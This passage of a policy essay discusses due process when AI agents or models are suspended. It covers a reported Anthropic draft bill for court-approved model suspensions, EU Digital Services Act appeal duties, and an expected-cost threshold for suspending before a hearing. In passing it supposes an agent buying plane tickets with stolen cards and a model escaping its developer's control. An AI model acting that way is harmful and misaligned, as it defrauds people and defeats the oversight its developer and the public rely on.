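The details of Anthropic's draft bill may change. The company's head of federal affairs describes the draft as a translation of its policy ideas for a small number of congressional offices (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

Anthropic understandably wants this, since the June export-control order kept two of its models offline until July 1 without a court's approval.

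Judges can act quickly. Alegeus asked for its order in the morning and had it by mid-afternoon. The bigger obstacle is that Commerce would have to prove a foreseeable and imminent danger involving more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. An agent buying plane tickets with stolen cards would fall far short of these requirements.

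The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model running. This is a serious flaw, because a judge needs to compare the two harms.

A compromise would let an official suspend a model for a few days without a judge's approval. The order would then lapse unless a judge extended it, so the developer wouldn't have to sue to get its model back. The government could act in the middle of the night, but it would have to bring its evidence to court within the week to keep the model suspended.

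### Reasons and complaints in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires private companies that store or publish material online for their users to give those users a form of due process. If a company suspends an account because it considers the user's material illegal or against its terms, Article 17 requires it to send the user a specific statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts, the rule the company relied on, any use of automated tools in the decision and the ways to challenge it. The company does not have to give notice in advance, but the user must receive the statement by the day the suspension takes effect.

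Online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, must also run a free complaints system that stays open for at least six months after a decision. They can't leave complaints to software alone. A user can then take the dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide. Its decision isn't binding, but the platform has to pay the body's fees if the user wins. Small platforms are mostly exempt from these extra duties.

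Little of this would clearly protect the travel company. Its German host stores customers' data, so the host might have to give a statement of reasons, but an ordinary host doesn't have to run a complaints system. An airline that sells only its own tickets isn't a platform, and a developer that just answers an agent's requests may not be covered. The law concerns what users post, but this complaint is about what an agent bought. The EU could extend the same duties to companies that suspend agents. An outside body would then have to decide disputes within days, because few small operators could survive a 90-day wait.

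### How sure to be before suspending

A revoking authority that receives a complaint has to decide whether to suspend the agent before hearing from its operator. A simple rule is to suspend it if the expected harm of waiting, pH, is greater than the expected harm of suspending, (1 − p)C. Here p is the probability that the agent is misbehaving, H is the harm a misbehaving agent would do before a hearing, and C is the harm of a wrongful suspension.

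Suspending first costs C if the agent is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Waiting costs H if the agent is misbehaving, so its expected cost is p × H. Suspending first is cheaper when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

p > C/(C + H)

Suppose that wrongly suspending the travel agent for a day would cost $100,000 in lost bookings, and that a misbehaving agent could do $900,000 of damage in the same day. The threshold for suspending before a hearing is $100,000/($100,000 + $900,000), or 10%. If the evidence suggests a 20% chance of misbehaviour, the expected cost is $180,000 for waiting and $80,000 for suspending, so the authority should suspend first. At 5%, the expected costs are $45,000 and $95,000, so the operator should get its hearing first.

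Faster hearings change how sure the authority must be before it suspends an agent. If the operator could get a mistaken suspension lifted within hours, the cost of the mistake (C) might fall to $20,000 and the threshold to about 2%. If the authority could instead hold a hearing within an hour of the complaint, the harm prevented by suspending the agent first (H) might fall to $100,000, which would raise the threshold to 50%. The breadth of the suspension matters even more. If stopping a whole model to prevent $900,000 of harm would wrongly cost its other users $50 million, the authority would have to be about 98% sure before stopping it.

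With a 10% threshold, about nine in ten agents suspended on borderline evidence will be innocent. The rule allows this because the total losses are lower, but it doesn't account for who bears them. The authority doesn't bear C, so it will tend to underestimate C. Compensating operators for wrongful suspensions would partly correct this. The authority also has to guess p, perhaps from a complaint by one of the operator's competitors.

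The rule also leaves out the harm that suspending a misbehaving agent can cause and the harm it can fail to stop. The travel company's honest customers would lose their bookings too, and the agent might carry on with another model. Blocking the agent's payments while letting it search for flights would often be better than either option in the formula. Putting a dollar value on H is also hard when people might die. Unlike the Mathews test, the rule doesn't account for how much a hearing would reduce mistakes.

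### What each model can offer

A government can offer every due process safeguard and is the only authority with its own courts, but it is slow. Dajaz1 got its domain back after a year, and a small operator might go out of business before winning its case. Suspension orders that expire unless a judge renews them would help such operators more than additional rights to appeal.

Developers can give specific reasons and have a second employee review the decision within a day, but that employee still works for the developer. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026, so most reviews would have to be brief and in writing. Anthropic could first review appeals from businesses whose agents are partway through customers' orders, and let those businesses take a rejected appeal to an outside body like those in Europe. An operator that stops its own agent doesn't owe the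 agent a hearing, but it owes its customers prompt notice and help with unfinished bookings.

Issuers in a federation can share an independent panel to hear appeals. Without one, the travel company might have to appeal separately to the payment company, the airlines and the hotels, which all relied on the same report. The issuer that made the report should send its evidence to the panel and the operator. If the operator wins, every member should restore the operator's access. The federation should give an issuer a hearing before expelling it, unless someone has stolen the issuer's keys.

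A small hotel can't hold a hearing for every program it turns away, and the travel company can book a room elsewhere. But the hotel's site could return a short reason and a contact address, so that an honest operator knows whether to fix its agent's signature or its behaviour. Very large platforms should offer operators both reasons and human review, much as the Digital Services Act requires for people's posts, because an operator refused by one of them can lose much of its business. A customer who withdraws an agent's permission owes nobody a hearing, because the calendar and the money belong to the customer.
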